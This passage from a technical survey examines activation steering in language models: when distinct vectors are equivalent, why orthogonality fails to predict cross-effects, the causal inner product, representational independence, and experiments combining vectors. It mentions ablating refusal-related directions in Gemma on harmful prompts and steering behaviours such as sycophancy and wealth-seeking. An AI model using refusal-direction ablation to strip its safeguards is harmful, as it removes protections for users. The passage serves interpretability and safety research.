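where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ change the logits equally. For example, suppose the output depends only on the sum of two coordinates, so that $J = (1, 1)$. The output ignores $v_0 = (-1, 1)$, so $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0) + v_0 = (0, 1)$ have exactly the same effect, even though they are at right angles.

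Their proposition states that, within this linear approximation, infinitely many vectors that are not multiples of $v$ are equivalent to it. It applies to a researcher who can read and edit activations at one layer and makes no further structural assumptions. It has three stated assumptions:

- The network is differentiable almost everywhere.
- The prompts are varied enough for different degrees of a trait to produce distinguishable activations.
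- The Jacobian is not zero, so steering can affect the output.

The proof also needs a direction in which changing the activation leaves the output unchanged, and these assumptions do not guarantee one. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so the Jacobian could be nonzero in every direction. As evidence that such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath show that activations from 200 prompts vary mainly along 57 to 139 directions, depending on the model and layer, but the output may also change along the other directions. The Jacobian also differs between prompts, so a vector that is equivalent on every prompt requires a direction that all of these Jacobians map to zero.

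Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector from 50 pairs of prompts and scored the steered answers with existing text classifiers. They compared vectors using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations, and counted two vectors as equivalent if $d$ was below 0.2.

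| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| $v$ against $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, ten draws | Average $d$ from 0.06 to 0.19, depending on trait and model |
| The same with 50 draws | Average $d$ from 0.08 to 0.29; above 0.2 in three of ten cases |
| $v$ against a vector found by principal component analysis | $d$ up to 0.25, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 |

Another test varied the topic and genre of the prompts. In that test, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on familiar kinds of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but by their own threshold these vectors were not equivalent.

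The small differences are also hard to interpret without knowing how much $v$ changed the scores. The researchers say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they tabulate only the differences between vectors. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores. This could happen because many directions control sentiment, or because neither vector changed the scores much.

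Their check on the logits suggests that the random perturbations affected the output. Adding a perturbation as long as $v$ to $v$ moved Qwen's logits 85–105% as far, and Llama's 54–84% as far, as steering with $v$ had moved them from their unsteered values. The researchers still count this check as support, because replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. In Qwen, adding the perturbation moved them 0.67–0.73 times as far as replacing $v$ did.

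Simple geometry predicts almost the same ratio. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector of the same length as $v$ is nearly perpendicular to it, so replacing $v$ with the random vector moves the activation about $\sqrt 2$ times as far as adding a perpendicular vector of that length. If the logits change in proportion to the distance moved, the ratio is $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$. Only the Llama ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are mostly lower than this.

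Despite these weaknesses, the paper usefully distinguishes a vector that works from one that represents a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional". Changing a text's formality with a vector does not show that the model stores formality along that direction.

If two vectors always produce the same logits, they have the same side effects, so their equivalence would be mostly harmless for a developer. (They could still behave differently when combined with another vector, which moves the activation to a point where the later layers may respond differently.) Vectors that match only on the target behaviour are more of a problem. Suppose sycophancy depends on the sum of two coordinates and hallucination only on the second. Then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ change sycophancy equally, but only $(0, 1)$ changes hallucination. A developer who has several vectors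 for one behaviour can choose the one that least affects a second behaviour, but must measure the second behaviour to find it.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

An experiment from 2024 gives further evidence that one behaviour can have many vectors. A researcher began with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model, answer in code. The researcher then used an optimiser to search for a perpendicular vector that would produce the same activations eight layers later, and repeated the search, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For about 700 vectors, the model's next-token probabilities stayed very close to those under the original vector. Most vectors up to the 800s still made the model write code, even when the prompt asked for something else.

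The new vectors were much longer, at around 20, and those that the researcher shortened to length 7 stopped working. One proposed explanation is that the model has a single code direction and each vector contains a little of it. Geometry limits how much each can contain. If $n$ perpendicular vectors of length $R$ have components $c_1, \dots, c_n$ along one unit direction, then

$$c_1^2 + \dots + c_n^2 \le R^2.$$

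With 700 vectors of length 20, the typical component along any single direction is at most $20/\sqrt{700} \approx 0.76$, so one direction could explain the result only if a small push along it were enough to produce code. The model may instead have several code directions, or the long vectors may push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches.

The researcher also averaged some of the vectors. Steering with the average of the first 20 did not produce code, but averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, the model produced code again, so the vectors could work together, although they all targeted the same behaviour.

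### Learning from pairs that differ in several concepts

A researcher who wants a vector for one concept could look for pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, but such pairs are hard to collect. The sparse shift autoencoder from the previous section can use pairs that differ in several concepts, because it describes each pair with as few changes as possible. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee that each learned direction matches one concept rests on four assumptions:

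1. Activations are linear in the concepts, so $z = Ac$, where $c$ lists the amount of each concept.
2. The concepts that change have linearly independent directions, so no combination of changes cancels out in the activations.
3. The observed changes span every combination of these concepts.
4. For every concept $k$, the pairs that leave $k$ unchanged include, between them, changes in all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

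The training must also limit the average number of concepts used per pair to the true average, which nobody knows for real text.

No pair has to change only one concept. Suppose there are three concepts and each pair changes two of them, with all three combinations equally common. The true description uses two non-zero numbers per pair. Replacing the first concept with the sum of the first and second means that pairs changing only the second and third concepts need three. This raises the average from 2 to 2.33, so the method rejects the mixture.

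Requiring the sizes of concept changes to vary continuously rules out accidental cancellation. Suppose instead that a third of the pairs change gender by one unit, a third change language by one unit, and a third change both by one unit in opposite directions. Describing the pairs by their true concepts, gender and language, takes 1.33 non-zero numbers on average. Describing them by "gender plus language" and language takes the same number, because the sum is zero whenever both change, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true concepts.

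One of Joshi and colleagues' datasets resembles this case. It consists of word pairs that change gender, language (English or French) or both, in equal numbers. All four of the pairs they print that change both match a feminine English word with a masculine French one, such as "widow" and the French word for widower, so a change towards French is also a change away from feminine. The method still recovered the concepts with a score of 0.89 out of 1, against 0.84 for an existing sparse autoencoder. It can therefore work on data that do not meet the theorem's conditions, but this score does not test the theorem. A better test used artificial data that did meet the conditions, with ten concepts and up to seven changing at once, and the method scored 0.993.

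The scores for truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal in the previous section are weak evidence about separation, because each dataset contains pairs built around a single behaviour. The results also depend on the model. On activations from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the method scored 0.43 for sycophancy, while an existing sparse autoencoder scored 0.49.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the directions by steering. They added a learned vector to the final-layer activation of one text and measured the result's cosine similarity to the activation of an actual text that differed from the first in that concept. Methods that recovered concepts better generally produced closer matches. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations transferred to words for household objects. A gender vector made female pronouns more common in text generated from prompts about stereotypically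 male jobs, and did so at a lower strength than the existing autoencoder needed.

However, when the autoencoder had more directions than there were changing concepts, recovery fell substantially while steering accuracy rose. A developer who chooses vectors by how well they steer may therefore choose ones that match the concepts less well.

### Splitting one vector into parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to separate an ordinary contrast between two sets of texts into its parts. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, pairs each activation from the positive set with the most similar one from the negative set and takes the difference. A sparse autoencoder then learns 16 directions from these differences and represents each difference with about four of them. The researchers steer the model with each direction, then use language models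 to describe what changed and to discard directions that are vague, irrelevant or duplicates.

They tested the method on two contrasts, biomedical answers against general ones and unsafe answers against safe ones. In one Qwen layer, the biomedical contrast split into cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. To measure whether a vector had a consistent effect, they steered answers to 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each answer. The score is the average similarity between these concepts, so a higher score means a more consistent effect. As a control, they applied the same filtering to 16 randomly chosen activation differences.

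| Contrast | Model and layer | Difference of means | Random differences, filtered | Learned directions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.209 | 0.331 |
| Biomedical | Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.329 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.249 | 0.455 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.389 | 0.406 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.549 | 0.438 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.230 | 0.423 |
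| Unsafe | Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.276 | 0.551 |
| Unsafe | Llama, 23 | 0.155 | none survived | 0.291 |

Filtering explains part of the improvement, since random differences that passed the filter usually beat the difference of means too. The autoencoder still did better than random selection in most cases and produced 36 usable directions in total, compared with 13. The unsafe contrast also contained parts related to refusal, so a vector can include components that work against the concept it is labeled with.

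The parts are not a unique set of basic concepts. A different random seed gave similar but not identical directions. In one Qwen layer, learning 128 directions instead of 16 raised the number that survived filtering from 7 to 33, and the new ones were generally more specific. As with the group-theoretic definition, someone has to choose how finely to divide the concepts, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim to have found the one correct division.

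They also report that different directions have distinguishable effects. Changes in an answer's meaning were much more similar when the same direction was applied to different prompts than when different directions were applied. But two vectors can have distinguishable effects without being independent, for example if each raises its own concept by ten points and the other's by five.

### Filtering out shared variation

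Xenos and colleagues' method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to remove confounds without anyone having to name them. It uses examples of many concepts and assumes that a direction along which the other concepts' examples vary a lot is probably a nuisance, such as topic or style. Let $\mu_G$ be the average of all the concepts' mean activations. For each concept $c$, the matrix $S_c$ records how far its examples lie from $\mu_G$ in every direction. For a target concept $t$ and a set $\mathcal N$ of other concepts, the method computes

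$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal N|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal N} S_c, \qquad v_t = W W^\top (\mu_t - \mu_G).$$

The columns of $W$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions where the target's spread most exceeds the average spread of the others. The weight $r$ sets how strongly the method penalises shared variation. Multiplying by $W W^\top$ keeps only the part of the concept's displacement that lies along these directions.

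In the test with the planted topic, the filtered vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the topic direction. Its score fell by 12%, to 0.543, while the unfiltered vector's score fell by 46%. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583, so the filter achieved most of that benefit without topic labels.

Xenos and colleagues then compared it with six other steering methods on three models and four benchmarks, and it had the best score in all 12 combinations. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

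| Benchmark (maximum score) | Unsteered | Instruction in the prompt | Difference of means | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| AxBench (2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality traits (100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept helped, but the method beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations even when both were fixed. In a blind study on AxBench, 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the automated judge did.

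These scores measure the target concept and the quality of the answer, so they give only indirect evidence that the vector does not affect other concepts. The filter may also miss the confounds that matter most for safety. If invented facts are common in the sycophantic examples but rare in the examples for every other concept, the filter will tend to treat hallucination as a distinctive part of sycophancy and keep it. Adding hallucination to the other concepts would penalise that direction, but could also remove the part of sycophancy that overlaps with it.

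### Two recovered vectors at once

All three constructive methods make it more plausible that a vector targets one concept. But in the reported steering tests, the researchers applied the recovered vectors one at a time. They did not measure how a vector for one concept affected another concept's score, or whether two vectors kept their separate effects when used together.

Joshi and colleagues' assumptions do predict what should happen. If $a_j$ and $a_k$ are the true directions for two concepts, then

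$$z + \lambda a_j + \mu a_k = A(c + \lambda e_j + \mu e_k),$$

where $e_j$ and $e_k$ each stand for one unit of a single concept. Adding both vectors should therefore produce the activation of a text in which both concepts have changed and nothing else has. Their word pairs would allow a simple test, because some of them change gender and language together. A researcher could add both vectors to the activation of the first word and compare the result with that of the second. Success would support independence in the final-layer activations, where the assumption of linearity has the most theoretical support. It would say less about vectors added at middle layers, because the later layers could still make them interact.

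## Orthogonality, causal separability and representational independence

Ten steering vectors make 45 pairs, and testing a pair means running the model with each vector, with both and with neither. A way to predict interference from the vectors or the model's activations would therefore be useful. The angle between two vectors takes the least compute to calculate. Researchers often take a right angle as a sign of independence, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

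### What the angle leaves out

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles, adding $v_2$ does not change the activation's component along $v_1$:

$$v_1 \cdot (h + \beta v_2) = v_1 \cdot h.$$

This would be enough if behaviour 1 depended only on that component. But it may depend on a different direction, like the vector $p$ in the earlier sycophancy example. When the score is not linear in the activation, its gradient takes the place of $p$. Let $y_1(h)$ be the score for behaviour 1 as a function of the activation, and let $w_1$ be the list of its derivatives with respect to the coordinates of $h$. For a small strength $\beta$,

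$$y_1(h + \beta v_2) - y_1(h) \approx \beta\, (w_1 \cdot v_2).$$

So, to first order, steering with $v_2$ changes behaviour 1 by $w_1 \cdot v_2$ per unit of strength, an expression that does not contain $v_1$.

Suppose $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_1 = (1, 0.5)$, so that $v_1$ raises its own behaviour by 1 per unit. Here are two candidates for the second vector:

| $v_2$ | $v_1 \cdot v_2$ | Cross-effect $w_1 \cdot v_2$ |
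|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(-0.5, 1)$ | −0.5 | 0 |

Of the two vectors, only the perpendicular one interferes. The angle between steering vectors reliably indicates interference only if $w_1$ is parallel to $v_1$.

Independence also requires that $v_1$ not change behaviour 2. If the gradient of behaviour 2 is $w_2 = (0, 1)$, then $w_2 \cdot v_1 = 0$, so $v_1$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ meet the independence requirement in both directions, even though they are 117 degrees apart.

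A developer who knows the gradient can use it to repair a vector:

$$v_2' = v_2 - \frac{w_1 \cdot v_2}{w_1 \cdot w_1}\, w_1.$$

For $v_2 = (0, 1)$ this gives $(-0.4, 0.8)$, which points the same way as $(-0.5, 1)$. The more common fix, subtracting the projection onto $v_1$, would leave $(0, 1)$ unchanged.

The percentage of sycophantic answers is hard to differentiate, so computing the gradient requires a substitute, such as the log-odds of the sycophantic option in a multiple-choice question. The gradient also differs between prompts. It changes as the activation moves, so the formula may be inaccurate at the large strengths that steering often requires. If adding $v_1$ changes $w_1 \cdot v_2$, the two vectors interact.

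A cosine near zero is also weak evidence that two concepts are independent, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about ±1/64, or ±0.016. Perpendicular vectors can even have the same effect. For example, hundreds of perpendicular vectors each made a small model write code.

### Side effects between personality traits

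Personality traits allow a direct comparison between the angles separating steering vectors and the side effects of steering with them. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for ten traits, two opposites for each of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use. They added the vectors at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had another language model score each trait from 0 to 100. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal. This overstates their orthogonality, since the cosine was 0.751 between calm and dependable and 0.601 between nervous and careless.

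For the second of these pairs, they steered with the nervous vector alone and scored both traits.

| Strength of the nervous vector | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 increased nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that steering stays well targeted even when vectors are not perpendicular.

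It is also evidence that the cosine is a bad predictor. If carelessness depended only on the component along the careless vector, and the two vectors were about equally long, then the nervous vector at strength 2 would act like the careless vector at strength 1.2. But the nervous vector at strength 2 raised the careless score only to 18.2, while the careless vector raised it to 83.8 at strength 1.

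The side effect was additive in the one combination tested. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector. They report that each unit of its strength changed agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 increased extraversion by only 1.1 points, within the uncertainty of the measurement. The side effect was 11% of the main effect, not much lower than 18%, but the percentage looks large because agreeableness started at 91 and had little room to rise. Side effects are easier to compare in points when one of the scores is close to its limit.

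Only the nervous–careless experiment reports both a cosine and a side effect for the same pair. It shows that a large cosine can occur with a fairly small side effect, but we can't tell from one pair whether larger cosines generally go with larger side effects.

Overlap between traits may also help the vectors work. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed one direction for each of the five personality traits and projected them onto a shared low-dimensional subspace, which kept over 95% of what they call the inter-trait energy. Perpendicular directions of equal length would not compress like this, because each would need its own dimension. Bhandari and colleagues keep the overlap on purpose, and point out that psychologists find correlations between traits such as openness and extraversion.

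Removing a steering vector's overlap with another direction can weaken its effect. Suppose behaviour 2 has the gradient $(0.5, 1)$. Steering with $(0.6, 0.8)$ changes behaviour 2 by 1.1 per unit, but steering with only the part perpendicular to $(1, 0)$, which is $(0, 0.8)$, changes it by 0.8.

### Concepts that can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from the concepts instead. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, they call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language and gender are separable because English and French each have a male and a female word for a monarch ("king" and "queen", "roi" and "reine"). Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because an English word can't become both French and Russian at once.

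This resembles the requirement that concepts form a direct product. Sycophancy and hallucination don't meet that requirement when a user insists on a wrong potassium value, for the same reason.

Park and colleagues connect separability to geometry at the last layer, where the mathematics is simple. Let $\lambda$ be the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ the vector that the model stores for the output word $y$, known as its unembedding. The model's preference for one word over another is

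$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The gradient of this score is $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, whatever the activation, so the first-order formula is exact here at every strength. If the differences for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and other such pairs all point the same way, a single direction $\gamma_W$ describes gender. A vector $\lambda_W$ then changes gender and nothing separable from it if

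$$\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is separable from gender. This is the condition $w_1 \cdot v_2 = 0$ again, with steering vectors and gradients in separate roles.

### Why ordinary angles depend on the coordinates

The two roles matter because a change of coordinates affects them differently. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace every unembedding $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every activation $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed). All the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ stay the same, so the model makes identical predictions. For example, let

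$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for concept 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Gradient for concept 2 | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Steering vector for concept 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Steering vector for concept 2 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Angle between the steering vectors | 90° | 135° |
| Cross-effects | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The training objective depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it doesn't favor one set of coordinates over the other. The angle between the steering vectors therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the product of a steering vector and a gradient is the same in both.

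Whether angles are meaningful therefore depends on which changes of coordinates one treats as producing an equivalent representation. Rotations preserve angles, but invertible matrices generally do not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) centers on this choice and argues that the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

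### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues' solution is to measure angles differently. They look for a symmetric matrix $M$ such that separable concepts are at right angles in the sense that

$$\langle \gamma_W, \gamma_Z \rangle_C = \gamma_W^\top M \gamma_Z = 0.$$

They call this a causal inner product. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts, it also converts gradients into steering vectors through $\lambda_W = M\gamma_W$. The inner product of concepts $W$ and $Z$ is then $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z$, the cross-effect of steering $W$ on $Z$. They scale each direction so that its inner product with itself is 1, so the inner product of two concepts can be read as the ratio of the cross-effect to the main effect.

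To find $M$, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, doesn't help much in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows $M$ down but leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives the inverse of the unembeddings' covariance matrix:

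$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}.$$

The earlier two-dimensional example fits this recipe. If the covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the gradients $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$ by $M$ gives $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, the pair of steering vectors without cross-effects.

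According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), these assumptions are appealing because together they motivate an ideal setting in which steering could be "lossless and safe".

### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and four changes of language. They estimated each concept's direction from 4 to 63 word pairs. For every concept except the part-whole relation, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did.

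Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with three of the four language changes, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

They then steered the last layer on 15 prompts whose next word should be "king". The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king", as the theory predicts.

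The ordinary inner product worked surprisingly well on Llama 2, where most separable concepts were perpendicular under it too. But the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many concepts it should have been separate from, and the change from English to French looked nearly unrelated to the other language changes, even those involving French. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked.

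Critics question how much the near-right angles prove. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not appear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, and that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even if nothing is causally separable.

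This undermines the claim that models have learned to keep separable concepts apart. It matters less to someone who wants to steer at the last layer, because a small dot product of the steering vector and the gradient means a small cross-effect, whatever the reason. The critics' point does mean that pairs far from perpendicular are more informative.

### Additive embeddings and independent factors

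Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, connect geometry to probability in models that match images with captions. Such a model gives each caption a vector $u$ and each image a vector $v$, and treats the log-probability of the pair as $u \cdot v$ plus a constant. Consider captions that combine a colour with an object. Their vectors are additive if

$$u_{\text{blue bike}} = u_0 + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{bike}},$$

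and likewise for the other combinations. An equivalent condition is that changing the colour has the same effect for every object:

$$u_{\text{blue bike}} - u_{\text{red bike}} - u_{\text{blue house}} + u_{\text{red house}} = 0.$$

The left-hand side has the same form as the interaction between two steering vectors.

Because the vectors appear in an exponent, adding them multiplies probabilities. If the caption vectors are additive, then $p$ splits into one term for the colour and one for the object, so the colour and the object are independent given the image. Once we know the image, knowing that the caption says "bike" doesn't help us predict the colour word. Trager and colleagues prove that the converse also holds if the image vectors span the whole space.

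They also prove a link between additivity and the symmetry definition. The group here consists of swaps, such as exchanging red and blue while keeping the object the same, and has one factor for colours and one for objects. Caption vectors that are linearly disentangled with respect to this group are additive. The converse holds if the vectors span as many dimensions as additivity allows. Neither result requires colours and objects to be at right angles.

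In practice, additivity held approximately in CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. On a set of photographs labelled with an adjective and a noun, Trager and colleagues replaced each of 28,175 caption vectors with the sum of an adjective vector and a noun vector, drawn from a total of 360. Accuracy at choosing the exact pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, but on photographs of shoes it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Additivity misses cases such as "green house", where "house" changes the meaning of "green".

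Trager and colleagues note that much of their reasoning carries over to language models, and Park and colleagues' results include a small example. After "Long live the", unsteered Llama 2 ranked "king" above "King" but "Queen" above "queen". If the unembeddings had been additive, capitalisation would have had the same effect on both words' scores. Gender and capitalisation were therefore not independent in this context, although they are causally separable.

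Dependence of this kind affects what "leaving a concept unchanged" means. Park and colleagues' theorem keeps the probability of $Z$ constant among outputs that share a value of $W$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the condition without that restriction, as

$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha \bar\ell_m) = \Pr(z \mid \ell),$$

where $\bar\ell_m$ is the steering direction for concept $m$ and $z$ is any concept separable from it. The two versions agree if the concepts are independent given the context, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose that 80% of a model's sycophantic answers invent a fact and 20% of its other answers do. A vector that lowers sycophancy from 50% to 10% without altering either rate also lowers hallucination, from 50% to 26%. It satisfies the first condition perfectly, yet a developer who compares behaviour scores will find a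 cross-effect of −24 points.

### From words at the last layer to behaviour

The theory relies on log-odds being linear in the activation, which is true only at the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against using the results to justify claims about earlier layers. Yet steering usually works best in the middle of a network. They cite a study of a 28-layer model in which the 15th layer was best for steering behaviours including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. Between that layer and the output, gradients change with the activation, so there may be no single matrix $M$ that turns every gradient into a selective steering vector. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim about linear representation should name the model, layer, concept and data.

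The theory is also limited to single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens, and that one pair can correspond to several concepts. Both problems apply to sycophancy, and no list of word pairs like "king" and "queen" separates flattery from honest agreement.

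*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts that are related to varying degrees. It applied the causal inner product to all 28 pairs of eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When two language changes had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly perpendicular. This can happen by chance in high dimensions, so Marinov and colleagues concentrated on the exceptions and found that these followed known similarities between languages. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly distinguished French texts from Spanish ones, while the direction for gender did not.

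They suggest using such overlaps to anticipate side effects. For example, a safety filter developed in English might partly carry over to Spanish, and less well to a more distant language. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Steering with the language vectors shifted the log-odds of the target words in the expected direction but had a limited effect on generated text. A vector can therefore satisfy the geometric condition and still be of little use for steering.

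### Expression at every layer

Wollschläger and colleagues' criterion, representational independence, takes the later layers into account. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$, and let $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(b)}$ be the activation there when direction $b$ has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Two directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent if, at every layer under consideration,

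$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, a\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(b)}, a\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, b\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(a)}, b\big).$$

In words, ablating either direction must not change how closely the activation aligns with the other.

Perpendicular directions can fail to be representationally independent. Wollschläger and colleagues took two perpendicular directions connected with refusal in Gemma 2 2B and measured the activation's cosine similarity with each, layer by layer, at the last token of 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction reduced the activation's alignment with the other in the later layers. A third direction, which they had optimised for representational independence, was almost completely independent of one of the original two.

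Ablating one direction can change a later layer's value along an orthogonal direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the next layer adds the second to the first whenever the second is positive. The activation $(1, 2)$ then becomes $(3, 2)$. If a developer first ablates the direction $(0, 1)$, the activation becomes $(1, 0)$, which the next layer leaves unchanged. The ablation changed only the second number, but after the next layer the first number is 1 instead of 3.

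The cosine is an imperfect measure of expression because ablation also shortens the activation. For example, ablating $(0, 1)$ from $(3, 4)$ leaves the component along $(1, 0)$ at 3 but raises the cosine with $(1, 0)$ from 0.6 to 1. Two directions that never influence each other can therefore fail the test. However, shortening cannot explain the result in Gemma, where the cosines fell, because shortening alone would have raised them.

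The experiment shows that orthogonality does not guarantee independence, but because both directions concerned the same behaviour, it does not show how often orthogonal directions for two different safety concepts would fail to be independent. The criterion also covers only ablation, so testing independence under activation addition would require repeating the measurement with a vector added.

More importantly, the criterion has the same weakness as the angle, because it compares directions only with each other and not with the model's behaviour. Suppose the later layers pass the activation on unchanged and the score for behaviour 1 is the first number plus half the second. Ablating $(0, 1)$ from $(3, 4)$ leaves the component along $(1, 0)$ at 3 in every layer, as the criterion requires, but the score drops from 5 to 3. A pair can also fail the criterion even though the ablation has no effect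 on behaviour. This happens when the ablation changes the alignment with the other direction only in layers where nothing further on uses it.

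## What happens when several steering vectors are applied together

Angles and ablation tests can at best predict interference. Observing it requires adding several vectors to a model together and measuring each behaviour. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2024, and their results range from near-total failure to better control than prompting gives. The results differ partly because researchers applied the vectors at different strengths and layers.

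### One merged vector or five separate ones

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran the first careful test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviours: myopia (taking a small reward now over a larger one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's politics). For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 500 two-choice questions, then measured how often the model chose the answer matching the behaviour on new questions.

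They first tuned each vector alone, rejecting any strength at which more than 5% of the answers were invalid or more than 95% were the same. The second limit matters because the answer matching the behaviour was A as often as B, so a broken model that always answers "A" scores 50%, which can look like a moderate effect. Within these limits, four of the vectors both increased and decreased their behaviours at layer 15, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

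Next they merged the five vectors into one and applied it at the same layer. They tried eight variants, taking the sum or the mean of the vectors, with each at its tuned strength or at strength 1, and adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia still changed substantially in the intended direction, and not in every variant. Subtracting the sum of the tuned vectors made the model more myopic than it was without steering. No variant kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the immigration score and subtracting it raised the score, the reverse of what the single immigration vector did.

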